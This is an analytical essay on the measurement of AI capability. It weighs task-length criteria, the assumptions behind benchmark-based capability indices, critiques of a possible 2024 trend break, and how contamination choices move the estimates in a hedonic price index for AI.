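The mapping gives the units a meaning they lacked, because an increase of 0.19 now corresponds to a doubling of task length. It also shows that the capability scale predicts something that wasn't used to build it. It can't show whether a system that handles tasks twice as long is twice as capable or one step more capable. The R² was calculated on the logarithm of task length because its relationship with capability is close to a straight line, but that fit is equally good evidence that exp(3.69 × capability) is proportional to task length.

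A criterion also depends on which tasks it uses. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the task length for one class of software work at around 20 times the figure for METR's tasks. The gaps between systems in log task length would not change if that factor were the same for every system, but they would if it were larger for newer systems.

At the top of the scale, the criterion can lack tasks long enough to measure a system. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used a correlation of this kind to predict a task length of around 40 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, but the longest task in the benchmark was 30 hours.

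### The "no good y-axis" argument

Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that most benchmark scores give only a rough order of systems, not the size of the gaps between them. If a benchmark happens to include many problems of similar difficulty, a small improvement around that level earns many points. Lizka is less concerned about measures with natural units, such as task length.

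Lewis doesn't accept that exception. Claude Opus 4.5 had a task length of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a task length of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one update would be a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to and including Opus 4.5. Lewis suspects that the exponential growth comes from the human completion times METR uses to measure task length. The time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability would produce exponential gains in task length.

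The ECI has a different weakness because its distances depend on the assumed curve. Suppose three systems score 50%, 88% and 98% on one benchmark. The two gaps are nearly equal on a logistic curve, at 2.0 and 1.9 units, but the second is about a quarter of the first on the straight line that Ho and colleagues tried as an alternative. Lewis concedes that replacing the curve for all benchmarks at once would probably not change the broad trend.

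Lewis finds it harder to defend the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape. Epoch AI's formula lets benchmarks differ only in difficulty and slope, and there is no obvious reason why chess puzzles and science questions should both follow it. An analyst who drops the assumption has to use a method like Mokken scaling, which requires only that success rises with ability, but which ranks systems without measuring the gaps between them.

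This matters for the apparent break in 2024. Developers introduced reasoning models at about the time that many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared. By Lewis's calculation, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. The index may have shifted towards measuring what the new systems do best. METR's task suite also combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and its trend bends near the point where the two sets meet. Both measures bend in the same year, but they may share a fault instead of confirming each other.

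Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since it would look the same if capability growth had sped up and the newer benchmarks were sharper. Refitting the index using only benchmarks older than the systems they score would help, although there might be too little data to show much.

The best reply to Lewis is that a scale can be justified by the simple relationships it produces. One commenter on the post observed that even the Kelvin scale isn't obviously the right one, because a degree near absolute zero is much harder to achieve than a degree at room temperature. Physicists use it because the laws of heat take a simple form on it. The capability scale has some support of this kind. Capability rose in roughly straight lines with time, the logarithm of training compute and the logarithm of task length, though Ho and colleagues gave their formula none of this information. An arbitrarily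 warped scale would probably have made all three relationships curved.

The reply partly succeeds, because it gives a reason to prefer this scale to most others, which may be enough for forecasting. But the exponential version gives laws that are just as simple, with powers in place of logarithms. The three straight lines also aren't independent, because compute, task length and the date all increased together. Lewis adds that liquid thermometers differed only slightly, while measures of AI give curves with different basic shapes.

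### What a unit of capability costs

Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option because money has a clear unit. But tracking the price of AI at constant quality still requires a capability scale with meaningful distances, and Zhu's price index shows that the result can depend heavily on those distances.

The index is hedonic, meaning it estimates from posted prices how much buyers pay for extra capability and subtracts that amount. Suppose a new system costs the same as an old one and is one standard deviation more capable. Its quality-adjusted price is 63% lower if a standard deviation adds 1.00 to the logarithm of the price, and 38% lower if it adds 0.48.

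Those two values are Zhu's median estimates before and after removing six benchmarks flagged for possible contamination. The six were among the ten anchors that link older and newer systems, and they had behaved differently for systems released in different years. That is consistent with leaked questions but has other possible explanations. Removing them hardly changed the ranking (the correlation was 0.998) or the average gain in capability, but it changed the spacing between systems enough to halve the estimate for one unit.

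A November 2026 revision of the study dropped a month whose prices came from a different source, which changed the main estimate from a fall of 0.73 log points a year to a fall of 0.51. The revision also reported results for three ways of handling error in the capability estimates.

| Treatment of capability estimates | Yearly fall, all anchors | Yearly fall, six removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
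| Taken as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Imprecise ones pulled towards the average for their entry month | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Replaced by random draws from their plausible range | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

The first row is a fall of 59% a year with all the anchors and 32% without the six. Under the third treatment, which Zhu had chosen in advance, the change is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Zhu says this treatment understates the link between price and capability, so it would tend to hide the effect.

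In all six cases the central estimate is well above 0.07, the yearly fall in the prices of individual systems that stayed on the market. The study therefore supports the claim that the price of capability fell much more strongly than it supports any particular rate of decline.
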